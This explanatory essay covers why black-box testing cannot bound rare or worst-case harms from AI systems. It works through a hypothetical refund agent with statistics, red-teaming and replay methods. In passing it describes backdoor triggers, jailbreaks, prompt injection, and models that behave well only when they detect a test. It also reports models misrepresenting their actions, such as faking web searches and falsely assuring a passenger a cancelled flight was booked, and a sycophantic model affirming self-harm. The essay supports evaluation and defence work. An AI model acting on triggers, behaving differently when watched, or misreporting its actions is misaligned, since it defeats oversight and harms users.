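# Safeguards for AI Systems When Testing Cannot Bound Worst-Case Risk

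## The release decision and the terms it needs

Developers of artificial intelligence use test results to help decide whether to release a new model. Most of this testing is black-box testing, in which the tester gives the model an input, such as a question or a document, and reads the output without looking at the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour) or its internal activity as it computes. Black-box tests find many faults. But developers, and regulators who check their decisions, also want an upper limit on the harm the model could do once people are using it. For rare and serious harms, a record of good answers may not provide that limit. When it doesn't, the release decision has to rest partly on other safeguards.

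### How developers test a model

The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the usual routine. Testers assemble prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, score the model's responses, and compare the result with an earlier model's or with a threshold. They then publish the result in a safety report or a system card, the document that accompanies a release. AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. Because the questions stay the same, testers can use them to compare each new model with earlier ones.

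Tests that ask single questions miss failures that emerge over a longer exchange. A model may answer properly at first but give in after a user gradually shifts the context, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, which describes a paper that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published on 13 November 2026. Companies have begun to test for this. OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page.

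In red-teaming, people or automated systems play the attacker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team has an advantage over a benchmark because it can adapt to the system and design inputs to bring out its worst behaviour. The results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and whether the model can use tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites one large competition in which entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in production.

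Software can do much of the attacking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes Garak, a public scanner supported by NVIDIA that collects known techniques for exploiting language models. Automated attacks now include text jailbreaks, prompts that mix text with images, and agents that explore a system by themselves. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), they have made red-teaming broader and easier to repeat. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends using software for breadth and human attackers for depth. The next step is "shadow mode", in which the agent works on real requests while the surrounding software blocks any action that would have an outside effect.

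This work changes what companies release. OpenAI changed the threshold at which its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after tests showed that the models were less resistant to jailbreaks than before, according to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### What a release decision has to claim

When a model fails a test, the developer can try to fix the fault, but a pass is harder to use because the release decision concerns requests that nobody has sent yet. The Singapore Consensus describes the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst the model can do, whereas a release decision needs an upper bound. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch that a version of GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, to the point of affirming unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

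An upper limit on risk also has to refer to a particular use. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) separates the severity of a behaviour from its risk: a model may have a severe fault in general, but risk arises only where the fault affects real users, institutional procedures and sensitive information. For example, a chatbot that makes up company policies is a nuisance in a demonstration but costs customers money on an airline's help page.

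The first step is to establish what inputs the model will receive. The *test distribution* is the mix of inputs it receives in testing, such as how many are polite, how many are in Spanish, and how many come from someone trying to cheat. The *deployment distribution* is the mix it receives in use. Kaur argues that any safety evaluation needs test inputs that represent deployment, a large enough sample, and some reason to think that good behaviour on the test prompts extends beyond them.

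Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives two cases in which the mix of conditions in testing differs from the mix in use. In one, a company tests a self-driving car almost entirely in fine weather, with very few drives in snow, and then sells it to someone who meets snow on nearly every trip. In the other, a company tests a chatbot on text that is nearly all polite, and after release some users write to it mainly in abusive language. Neither company has hidden anything, and both may have tested at length, but they have very little evidence about the conditions in which those customers will use the product.

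Snow and abuse are the *triggers* in these two cases. A trigger is an input, or a feature of inputs, on which an otherwise safe model behaves unsafely. Triggers can arise without anyone intending them. A trigger that an attacker has planted in a model, often a secret phrase, is called a backdoor. If a model behaves well only while it detects that it is being tested, its trigger is any reliable sign of real use.

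Epsilon (ε) is the share of test inputs that contain a trigger, and delta (δ) is the share of deployment inputs that contain it. For the driver in the snowy region, δ is close to 1, while ε in the company's data is close to 0.

How much this matters depends on what the model does when it meets the trigger. A *loss* is a score for how bad an outcome is, running from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst outcome on the scale. The loss gap, L, is the difference between the expected loss on trigger inputs and the expected loss on all others. *Deployment risk* is the expected loss per request under the deployment distribution:

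deployment risk = δ × (expected loss on trigger inputs) + (1 − δ) × (expected loss on other inputs)

When the model does no harm on other inputs, the second term vanishes and the risk is simply δ × L.

Some invented figures for the car show how much the expected loss can differ between the two distributions. Suppose the expected loss is 0 on a dry road and 0.02 on a snowy one, and that one test drive in a thousand takes place in snow. The average loss over the test drives is then 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.00002. For a customer who always drives in snow it is 0.02, a thousand times as much, with the same car and the same software. A tester who has thought of snow can look at the snowy drives separately and arrange for more of them, but can't do the same for a trigger nobody has thought of, because there is no label to sort by.

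### Average claims and worst-case claims

Deployment risk is the average harm over all requests. A *worst-case bound* is an upper limit on deployment risk that holds for every model consistent with the evidence. "Worst case" here refers to the riskiest of these models, not to the single worst request.

Two models can give the same answers to every test question even though one is safe throughout and the other contains a trigger that the questions never touched. The claim that models with this test record usually turn out well is about the average, and it may be true even if the developer has the second model. A worst-case bound has to cover that model too.

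*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that mainstream AI evaluation reports average performance, whereas safety work has to bound both the probability and the size of the worst outcomes. It compares this work to nuclear regulation. Nuclear regulators require several independent layers of defence rather than judging a plant by its expected outcome, and they explicitly analyse the uncertainty in the risk figure instead of accepting a single best estimate.

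Holding ordinary software to that standard is open to a fair objection. Srivastava concedes that the mathematical results in *Fundamental Limits* concern models built as worst cases, and do not imply that typical trained models hide triggers. If hidden triggers are uncommon, a developer who plans for them every time will usually spend a lot of money guarding against triggers that aren't there.

Whether the expense is worth it depends partly on whether anyone is looking for the trigger. Ordinary customers would hit it only by chance, but a fraudster who discovers wording that makes a chatbot pay out will use it again and may sell it to others. An input that was one in a billion last week then becomes common, and an average failure rate measured on last week's customers gives no protection against that.

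The release decision also depends on whether anyone can repair the harm. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable because its chatbot had told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after buying a full-fare ticket, when the airline had no such policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the airline had to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. The payment mostly repaired the harm.

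The same sort of mistake can have a greater effect when a system can take actions. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) relays a passenger's complaint that Delta's AI assistant, which can cancel trips, cancelled her flight home while assuring her that it was still booked. She said a replacement would have cost nearly twice as much. This is one customer's account, backed by a refund receipt she posted. If it is accurate, Delta could still have repaired most of the damage by giving her a seat on another plane.

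For harms like these, an average is often good enough. The company can release the system, count the errors, compensate the people affected and correct the fault. Beforehand, it needs to know roughly how much money to set aside.

Other harms cannot be undone. The Singapore Consensus notes that language models have been involved in suicides, sometimes after supporting a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs and plans. It also describes the risks from publishing a model's weights as irreversible, because anyone can download a copy and remove the safeguards. A developer cannot wait for the first few incidents to estimate how often such harms occur, because those are the incidents it meant to prevent. It needs an upper limit on their frequency before release, and that limit has to hold even if its model turns out to be an unusual one.

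### A refund agent

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to release an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions. The agent will answer 1,000,000 customer requests a day and can issue refunds without staff approval.

Most mistakes the AI system could make can be repaired. If it refunds 60 dollars instead of 40, the company can absorb the difference or ask for it back. The operator reserves the term "serious harmful action" for actions it cannot undo, such as a series of refunds to a thief who moves the money before anyone checks. It scores a serious harmful action as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, so the deployment risk is the probability that a request ends in a serious harmful action.

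The operator will tolerate one such action a year. A million requests a day comes to 365 million a year, so the tolerated risk is 1 in 365 million, or about 2.7 per billion requests. A system at exactly that level would average one serious harmful action a year, with none in some years and two or three in others.

The operator had to choose this figure itself. An organisation's risk tolerance, the level of risk it is willing to accept, is often implicit in company policy, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major regulatory framework specifies what level of risk is acceptable or how a company could verify mathematically that it complies. An operator that writes down "one a year" has at least made a claim that others can check.

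So far, the company's testers have drawn 10,000 requests independently from a test distribution they had built, and the agent took no harmful action on any of them. Here m, the number of independent tests, is 10,000. In use, the agent would handle that many requests in a little over 14 minutes.

The operator does not know ε or δ, because it does not know whether the agent has a trigger. It can still calculate how many trigger requests it could accept. If the agent does no serious harm on ordinary requests, the risk is δ × L, which has to stay below 2.7 in a billion. If every trigger request ended in a serious harmful action (L = 1), the operator could accept only one trigger request a year. If one in a hundred did (L = 0.01), it could accept a hundred a year, or fewer than one in every three million requests. A fraudster with a working trick could send a far larger share of requests than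 either limit allows.

Four further measures, all of which Srivastava names as additions to black-box testing, might close the gap between the clean record and the limit the operator wants. An *architectural constraint* is a limit built into the system's design that holds whatever the model outputs; for instance, a payment service may reject any refund above a set sum. A *training-time guarantee* is a property that follows from how the developer trained the model, and so does not depend on how the model behaved in tests. *Inspection of internals* means examining the weights, or the activity inside the model as it runs, for signs of a trigger that has not shown up in the outputs. *Deployment monitoring* means observing the released system's inputs, outputs or actions to detect harm and stop it. Companies already combine such measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026,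 describes layers that run from closed test environments during research to monitoring after release.

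## How much a clean test record can show

The refund agent's operator has run 10,000 tests without a serious harmful action. Suppose for now that the test requests come from the same distribution as the requests in use, and that a random request has probability p of ending in a serious harmful action. Then one test is clean with probability 1 − p, and m independent tests are all clean with probability (1 − p)^m.

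If p were large, a clean run would be a surprise. The usual convention is to find the p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty, and to rule out anything higher "at 95% confidence":

(1 − p)^m = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is very nearly e^(−pm), so pm has to equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Rounding that to 3 gives the upper limit:

p ≈ 3 / m

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who described it in a 1983 medical journal paper, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

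For the refund agent, the limit is 3 in 10,000. At a million requests a day, that allows up to 300 serious harmful actions daily. The agent may be far better than this, but an agent with that failure rate would still complete 10,000 tests without a failure one time in twenty. The 95% is how often the method would catch such an agent. It is not the probability that this agent is under the limit, which also depends on how likely the operator thought a bad agent was before testing.

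The operator's target is 1 in 365 million, so it needs 3 × 365 million clean tests, or about 1.1 billion. That is three years of the agent's entire traffic. One failure during testing raises the number of tests needed to about 1.7 billion.

At a thousand tests a second, software could run a billion in less than two weeks. It is harder to find a billion independent requests and judge what the agent did with each. Human reviewers who spent a minute on each test would need about 9,000 working years. An automatic scorer is faster, but if it catches only half of the harmful actions, the operator needs twice as many tests to establish the same limit on the rate of harmful actions.

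### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers who build aircraft control software faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails, so testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

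The example aviation system takes ten inputs a second, close to the refund agent's average of nearly twelve. But the aviation target is about a million times stricter per input than the operator's, so it requires an absurdly large number of tests, far more than the operator's already very large number.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways round the problem. One was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing because the remaining faults cause failures so rarely. They quote the reliability researcher Littlewood, who called models that extrapolate in this way "useless"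 for such strict requirements. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued similarly in a separate article the same year.

The other way was redundancy, where three teams write separate versions of a program and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Nor can testing establish independence for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A team could test them for a century, see no shared failure, and wrongly conclude that their failures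 were independent.

Systems that receive inputs less often are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test would shorten to 1.3 years by Butler and Finelli's figures. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The refund agent falls between these extremes because its tests are fast but its traffic is heavy.

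### How far a clean result should move the odds

The rule of three gives a limit, but a regulator may want to know something else: how much more confident should a clean run make anyone? Kaur answers with a likelihood ratio. She compares two hypotheses, one in which the model has a worrying harm rate and one in which it has a lower, acceptable rate. The ratio is the probability of a clean run under the first divided by its probability under the second:

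likelihood ratio = [(1 − worrying rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^m

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the tests have made no difference.

Suppose a model is tested on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, and that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be worrying but half that would be acceptable. A clean run is 0.77 times as likely at the worrying rate as at the acceptable one. Someone who began with even odds that the model had the worrying rate would end at about 44%, which gives little reason to release it.

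The refund agent's 10,000 clean tests all but rule out a rate of serious harm as high as once in 1,000 requests, since an agent with that rate would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing them all. An agent that does serious harm once in 10,000 requests would pass 37% of the time. An agent that does serious harm 36 times a year would be 0.999 times as likely to pass as an agent at the operator's target. The test record is therefore practically useless for telling those two apart, which is the distinction the operator cares about.

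Kaur, who works at the security vendor APIsec, turns the old result into sample sizes that a developer can look up before testing. She claims no new mathematics. A security vendor has a commercial interest in more demanding tests, but anyone with a calculator can check these figures. In the table, each column heading is the worrying rate, and the rows about odds compare a model that has that rate with a model that has half of it.

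| What a clean run should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worse model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave the worse model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the last row. AdvBench is large enough for every other row in the first column, but too small for any row in the other columns. In those columns, a developer with a clean AdvBench run can claim only the upper limit of 1 in 174.

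Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as a practical limit. A clean run of that size can halve the odds that a harm occurs at a given rate, rather than at half that rate, only if the given rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. To halve the odds that the refund agent does serious harm twice a year rather than once, the operator would need about 250 million clean tests.

Kaur also works out when one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong when the worrying rate is about 1.3 in 1,000. For rarer harms the failure is stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.7 at 1 in 1,000 and 266 at 1 in 100,000. For more common harms the clean run is stronger, and Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them worthless.

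That defence is weaker than it looks. If the worrying failure rate is 1 in 100, testers would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so a run with only one failure is also evidence for the safer model. The comparison then shows only that a clean run is stronger evidence of safety than a nearly clean one, which nobody would dispute. The two results favour different models, with the clean run as the stronger evidence, only when the worrying rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000. Her more general point still holds, because small benchmarks are informative about common harms.

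#### Similar prompts and adaptive attackers

All these numbers assume independent tests. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle its neighbours safely too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within groups

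Suppose the refund agent's testers had written 400 templates with 25 variants each, instead of drawing 10,000 independent requests, and the correlation within a group was 0.1. The design effect would be 3.4, so the 10,000 tests would provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. The upper limit would rise from 300 serious harmful actions a day to about 1,000. Kaur warns that using this smaller number in place of the actual test count is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the grouping directly.

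Developers don't always publish enough for an outsider to make the correction. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts rather than responses. Users receive responses, and the card doesn't include enough information to work out what share of the 1,640 were harmful.

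Independent tests are even harder to count when humans do the red-teaming. If an expert tries a hundred approaches, choosing each based on the last, the attempts are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires another operator to start afresh without knowing what the first one tried.

One red-team campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative rates rather than measured ones, that a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold (0.1 divided by 0.9), which would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team would break a safe model 85% of the time, five failed campaigns together would be weaker evidence of safety than that one. A high attack success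 rate is therefore a poor measure of a red team unless the team also reports how often its attacks succeed against acceptably safe models.

To measure the first rate, testers need a *positive control*, a model they know has the fault. The operator could train a copy of the refund agent to pay out on a secret phrase, give it to the red team without mentioning the fault, and count how often the team finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. The control is useful only to the extent that the planted fault resembles the one the operator fears. If the real agent behaves differently when it detects a test, the red team will find its fault less often than the control's.

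### From the test distribution to the deployment distribution

A clean record gives no upper limit on harm in deployment unless the test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, as assumed so far. The inputs on which a model does harm may make up a tiny share of the test distribution, as snow did in the car's tests, but nearly all of the deployment distribution in the extreme case that Kaur describes.

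Suppose, in a milder case, that a certain wording always makes the refund agent pay a thief, and that it occurs in 1 in 100,000 test requests. Ten thousand tests will miss it 90% of the time. If fraudsters then use it in 1 in 1,000 real requests, the operator loses 1,000 irrecoverable refunds a day, more than three times its supposed limit. This can happen even though the tests were a sound measurement of the test distribution.

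To apply a test result to deployment, a developer needs a *linking assumption*, a stated reason why the distributions of requests in testing and deployment are close enough. The assumption can be a numerical limit, such as that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in testing. If the operator could justify that limit, δ would be at most ten times ε for every trigger, and the limit on deployment risk would be ten times the limit from the tests, or 3,000 serious harmful actions a day. This bound is valid but disappointingly high. But nobody can check the ratio for a trigger that nobody has thought of, and Srivastava's formal lower bound for this kind of testing starts from the same gap.

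Kaur provides some evidence of how far apart the distributions are in practice, comparing two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This is to be expected, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check.

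*Bounding the Black Box* cites an earlier finding that minor syntax changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%. A linking assumption that covers a request's topic but not its phrasing would not account for these switches.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model's output is partly random, so a request that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the hundredth. A test that records only pass or fail leaves out how likely each request is to get a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured this probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They used the riskiest requests in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest would be in a much larger deployment.

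The elicitation probability is the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request. When the unwanted answer is a fixed string of words, the tester can instead calculate it directly from the model's output probabilities, which takes much less computation.

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate things like hundred-year floods from shorter records. It suggests how the largest values should grow as the number of requests increases. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare each one is, then extend the line to rarer requests.

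Suppose, for example, that the riskiest request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the riskiest in a thousand has 0.01. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so testing ten times as many requests reduces −ln p by a third. If this pattern continues, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of about 0.05, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 0.13. A tester who tried each request once might never have seen a harmful answer, yet could still predict that one request in 100,000 will produce one about 13% of the time.

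The experiments used Claude models and requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the team used only 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecast was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the team sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

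This improves on counting failures because the operator could use it to learn that the refund agent is close to failing even though all 10,000 tests came out clean. But it has serious problems as the basis for an upper limit, most of which Jones and colleagues acknowledge. Their forecasts assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. The fitted line depends on ten data points, which change from one sample to the next. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests, while a year of refund requests is 36,500 times larger than the operator's test set. They expect the line to extend further, but, as Butler and Finelli warned, a model that fits in the range where failures are observable may be wrong in the range where they aren't.

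A hidden trigger is the worst case for this method. If a secret phrase makes the agent pay a thief, tests without the phrase may not reveal the trigger. An agent with the trigger and a safe agent would then have the same ten highest scores and get the same forecast.

### Replaying past traffic

Another approach is to build tests from messages users have already sent, so that the tests resemble deployment. The Longterm Wiki describes production evaluations that OpenAI ran in December 2025, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a much fuller account. The researchers take ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model and remove information that identifies the users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply.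 Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers check the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

One study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, predictions from replayed traffic got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, about the same as chance.

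The forecasts of actual rates were more mixed. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model, though it did better for the categories that changed most. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

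Replay also gives the model less reason to suspect a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, replayed conversations would be much less likely than traditional evaluations to trigger that good behavior.

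Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change things. The operator can't let an unreleased agent issue real refunds, so something has to imitate the payment system. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools for coding agents. When they gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses, among other aids, a separate model did no better than chance at telling simulated runs from real ones. Without those aids, the separate model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 12% of the time.

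Outside evaluators rarely have a company's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes using public chat collections instead. Forecasts for the GPT-5 series based on one such collection, WildChat, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. That is quite good for a regulator that wants a rough independent check on common faults.

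The rule of three still applies to rare harms. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a replay of one million. They suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. OpenAI has announced a sampling method called LASER that uses classifiers to find the most useful data for safety evaluations. Such methods can make a sample of a given size much more informative, provided the classifier can at least roughly identify risky conversations.

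Replaying requests that customers sent to the operator's old chatbot would also leave a gap in testing the refund agent. The old chatbot couldn't pay anyone, so nobody had a reason to look for wording that would make it do so. Once the new agent can issue refunds, people will look for such wording, and their requests won't be in the logs. Williams and colleagues note more generally that their results are no evidence of robustness when a model suddenly gains new abilities to act. Logs from the agent's first weeks would be better evidence, but the operator can collect those only by releasing it.

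### Certifying a declared domain

*Bounding the Black Box*, by Levy and Perl, proposes a more formal arrangement, modelled on aircraft certification. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the certificate will cover. The developer then has to show, using only black-box tests, that the failure probability within that range is below the threshold.

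The tool for the second step, RoMA, makes many small random changes to one input, such as adding glare to a photograph. For each altered version, it records the system's confidence in the leading wrong answer. If those confidence values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate how often they would be high enough to cause an error, even if no error occurred during the test. A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

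Like extreme-value forecasting, RoMA reduces the testing needed by making an assumption about the shape of the tail. Levy and Perl report that its estimates were within 1% of the exact answer on small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons. That's encouraging for ordinary error rates, but it is little evidence that RoMA can verify a threshold of 2.7 in a billion, where an error of even a thousandth of a percentage point would be thousands of times larger than the threshold itself.

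The margin for sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. gRoMA calculates it with Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't take into account that failures are rare. To get the margin down to t at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 1.5 / t² inputs. If t is the refund agent's target, that comes to roughly 200 million billion inputs, more than any developer could test, compared with 1.1 billion for the rule of three. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is conservative and might lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

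When testers swap random characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, a language model's confidence values often fail the check for a bell curve. The estimates can still be accurate, and in one comparison they were within 0.2 percentage points of the true figure, but the formal guarantee requires a bell curve. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the values pass the check, and marking the rest as uncertified.

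The proposal's first step is its most useful, because it requires a written statement of which inputs the safety claim covers and what failure rate is acceptable. The worked example is an automatic braking system, with conditions divided into glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, each weighted by how often drivers will meet it. This makes part of the linking assumption explicit, so a regulator can dispute the weights. The certificate no longer holds if road conditions move outside the declared range.

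The operator could use such a certificate to support a claim about customers who mistype or rephrase ordinary requests, but not a claim about fraud, because RoMA treats failures as random accidents and does not cover deliberate attacks.

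## Proofs that querying cannot reveal some risks

The refund agent's operator can't check a linking assumption for triggers that nobody has thought of. In *Fundamental Limits*, a February 2026 preprint, Srivastava works out how large the error in a risk estimate can be without a linking assumption.

### Two agents with the same test record

Imagine two versions of the refund agent. One never does serious harm. The other gives the same answers as the safe one to every request without the trigger, but may do serious harm when the trigger appears. A tester receives one of the two, sends it m requests drawn independently from the test distribution, and then estimates its deployment risk.

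Each test request contains the trigger with probability ε, and the agents can behave differently only on requests that contain it. The probability that none of the m requests contains the trigger is (1 − ε)^m. In that case, both agents produce the same transcript (the full record of requests and answers), so the tester gives the same estimate for both.

But the safe agent's true risk is 0 and the other's is δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2.

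Now suppose a coin toss decided which agent the tester received. When no trigger has come up, the tester can only guess, and half of all guesses are wrong. The estimate therefore lands on the wrong side with probability at least ½(1 − ε)^m. Multiplying this by the size of the error gives Srivastava's bound:

expected error ≥ ½(1 − ε)^m × δL/2 = (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

This is an average over the two agents, so the expected error must be at least this large for at least one of them. Statisticians call this approach Le Cam's two-point method.

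Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test requests but 1 in 5 real ones, and the agent does serious harm whenever it does. Then ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.2 and L = 1. There is about a 90.5% chance that none of the operator's 10,000 tests contains the trigger, so the expected error is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. At a million requests a day, that is an error of at least about 45,000 serious harmful actions a day, but the operator needs an estimate accurate to about one a year.

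A trigger in a fifth of all requests is an extreme case, but the error shrinks only in proportion to δ. If fraudsters sent the trigger in one of every 1,000 requests, the expected error would still be at least 226 serious harmful actions a day.

The bound also understates the tester's worst-case error. A tester who ignored the tests and always answered 0.1 would be wrong by 0.1 whichever agent they had. In the first example, the best possible strategy reduces the worst-case error only to about 0.095, roughly twice Srivastava's figure.

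A tester who knows δ can still state a valid upper limit, since "the risk is at most 0.2" is true of both agents. But the tester could have said that before running any tests, and would have to say it about the safe agent too, so the operator could never release anything.

More tests help only if the trigger is in the test distribution. If it appears in 1 in 100,000 test requests, a tester would need 100,000 requests on average to see it once, and about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it, by the rule of three. If ε is 0, the error stays at δL/4 however many tests the operator runs. The operator doesn't know ε, so it can't tell whether more testing would help.

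With a linking assumption, the operator could lower the bound by running more tests. If δ could be at most 10ε, as in the earlier example, then with 10,000 tests and L = 1 the bound would be highest for a trigger that appears in 1 in 10,000 test requests, at about 92 serious harmful actions a day, which is still far above the target.

The proof assumes that the unsafe agent behaves exactly like the safe one on every request without the trigger. A real model with a trigger might also behave slightly differently on ordinary requests, and a tester could detect that difference.

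### Testers who choose their questions

A red team adapts its queries to the answers it gets, so it might find a trigger that random sampling would miss. Srivastava proves a separate bound for adaptive testers by placing the triggers at random.

In Srivastava's construction, every possible request gets a random number between 0 and 1, and a request is a trigger if its number is below ε. The numbers come from a polynomial with m random coefficients, which makes the numbers of any m different requests independent of one another. Even after clean answers to the earlier requests, each new request therefore has probability ε of being a trigger, however the tester chose it. The chance of at least one hit in m requests is at most mε, and without a hit the tester can only guess.

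But scattering the triggers at random also protects the customers. Whatever mix of requests they send, the expected share that contains a trigger is ε, the same as in testing. The gap between the two agents' risks is therefore only εL, and the bound becomes:

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

This can never exceed εL/4. With the numbers from the example, it is 2.25 in a million, about 1/20,000 of the bound for random sampling. With 10,000 tests, it can't exceed about six serious harmful actions a day for any value of ε, while the rule of three already allows for 300. The theorem therefore adds little to simple counting for the operator, but it does show that choosing questions cleverly doesn't help against triggers that have no pattern.

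Srivastava also tries to extend this bound to triggers that change the model's answers only some of the time. The extension contains a mistake. Its formula gives zero when the trigger always works, but it should match the original theorem in that case. The main results don't depend on the extension.

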